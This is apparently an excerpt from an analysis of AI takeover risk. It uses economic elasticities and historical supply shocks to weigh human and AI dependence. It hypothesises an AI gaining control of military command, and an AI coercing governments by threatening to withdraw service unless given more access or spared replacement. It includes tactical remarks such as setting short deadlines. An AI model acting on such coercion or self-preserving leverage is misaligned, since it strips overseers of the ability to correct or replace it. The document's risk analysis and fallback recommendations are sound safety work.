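A country can lose much of its output without its government losing control. Factories closed across Slovakia and Bulgaria in 2009, but ministers still gave orders and people still followed them. If an AI system could cause a deep recession but had no control over weapons, communications or the police, people could probably endure the recession while they shut the system down. A loss of 47 percent of output is therefore not evidence that a takeover would succeed.

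However, people can lose control without losing output. Kulveit and colleagues describe a thriving economy in which people gradually lose any say over what it produces. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders issue an order, but automated forces ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but their response depends on the same kinds of systems. Output might not have fallen at all by then.

The elasticity that matters most for a takeover may therefore be that of a few functions, such as military command, communications and running the power grid. These may account for little spending, but losing them could still cause large losses, as the chip shortage did for German carmakers in 2021. Soldiers and police officers are also a safeguard because they can refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues note. Replacing them with AI would remove both that safeguard and the people who could take over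 if the AI failed.

The resilience literature is weakest on military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military uses out of their analysis because many are secret and the subject needs separate study. Their reasons for expecting slow and careful adoption may not hold for armies that fear falling behind an enemy.

### What AI systems would need from people

AI systems also depend on inputs they could not quickly replace. They need electricity, chips and cooling, and people currently do much of the work of supplying these and repairing what breaks. Sienicki and Sienicki list computing power, money, infrastructure and human help among the resources that determine what a capable system can do. If an AI system drove people away from their work before machines could replace them, it would face the same short-run limits as a country whose gas had been cut off.

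The formula can give a rough idea of this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour. Suppose AI systems tried to run such an economy with 90 percent less human labour.

| Elasticity | Output lost if people lose 90% of AI | Output lost if AI systems lose 90% of human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 84% |
| 1 | 21% | 75% |

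At all but the lowest elasticity, the AI systems are much worse off, because labour accounts for a far larger share of spending than AI does. But an attacker would need only enough power stations, data centres and repair workers to keep itself running, rather than the whole economy, and it could rely on installed chips and spare parts until it found replacements.

An AI trying to rule people might also keep them working. Staff at a power station may not know who is using the electricity, or may need the wages. Christiano expects many people to sympathise with the AI systems. Even workers who wanted to stop an attack would hesitate to cut off electricity that hospitals and homes also use. The limits on what AI can replace are therefore a stronger argument against a sudden attempt to eliminate people than against an attempt to rule them.

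These limits weaken as machines take over more physical work. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50 percent chance that people will gradually give up control in a way that leads to their extinction, most likely as AI automates enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. In that scenario, AI systems replace human labour before people die out, so people are no longer protected by a lack of substitutes for their work. Time to adapt therefore helps AI systems as well as people, and people are most exposed if they come to depend more on AI while it depends less on them.

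### Threats to withdraw AI

An AI system might be able to benefit from people's dependence on it by threatening to stop working unless they met a demand, such as giving it more access or cancelling plans to replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a situation in which no threat is necessary, because operators already fear the disruption a shutdown would cause. Similarly, fear of losing Russian gas contributed to German restraint in 2022 while the gas was still flowing.

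The force of such a threat depends on what people believe a withdrawal would cost, not on what it would actually cost. Suppose meeting the demand would cost a country 2 percent of a year's output, and its ministers see an even chance that the AI system would carry out its threat if they refused. If they believe a withdrawal would cost 3 percent of output, refusing has an expected cost of 1.5 percent, so they refuse. If they believe it would cost 12 percent, the expected cost is 6 percent, so they give in. The 3 and 12 percent figures are the highest losses in the ranges that "What if?" and Krebs, respectively, gave for Germany.

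Ministers probably care most about the damage in the first weeks. They may accept that the country would adapt within two years and still give in because they fear for the hospitals on the first night. Evidence of long-run adaptation does little to calm that fear, and the AI system could make it much worse by deliberately causing a brief outage.

Several things limit this kind of coercion. The system would have to get many copies of itself to refuse work at once, and its owners could try to restart an older version or switch to a rival. Carrying out the threat would also lose the system much of its power, because people would look for replacements and need it less each month. The Arab oil producers lost leverage in a similar way in the decade after 1973. An AI system would therefore do better to set a short deadline and avoid carrying out the threat. But if people gave in and remained just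 as dependent, it could make another demand.

Overestimating the damage from losing AI would make people more willing to give in, while underestimating it could lead them to refuse without preparing for it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsals of the switch, all of which reduce the damage from interrupting AI. Rehearsals would also provide evidence of how much damage to expect. If a hospital or power company regularly worked without AI for a few days, its managers would know which tasks failed first and how long their staff could keep going.
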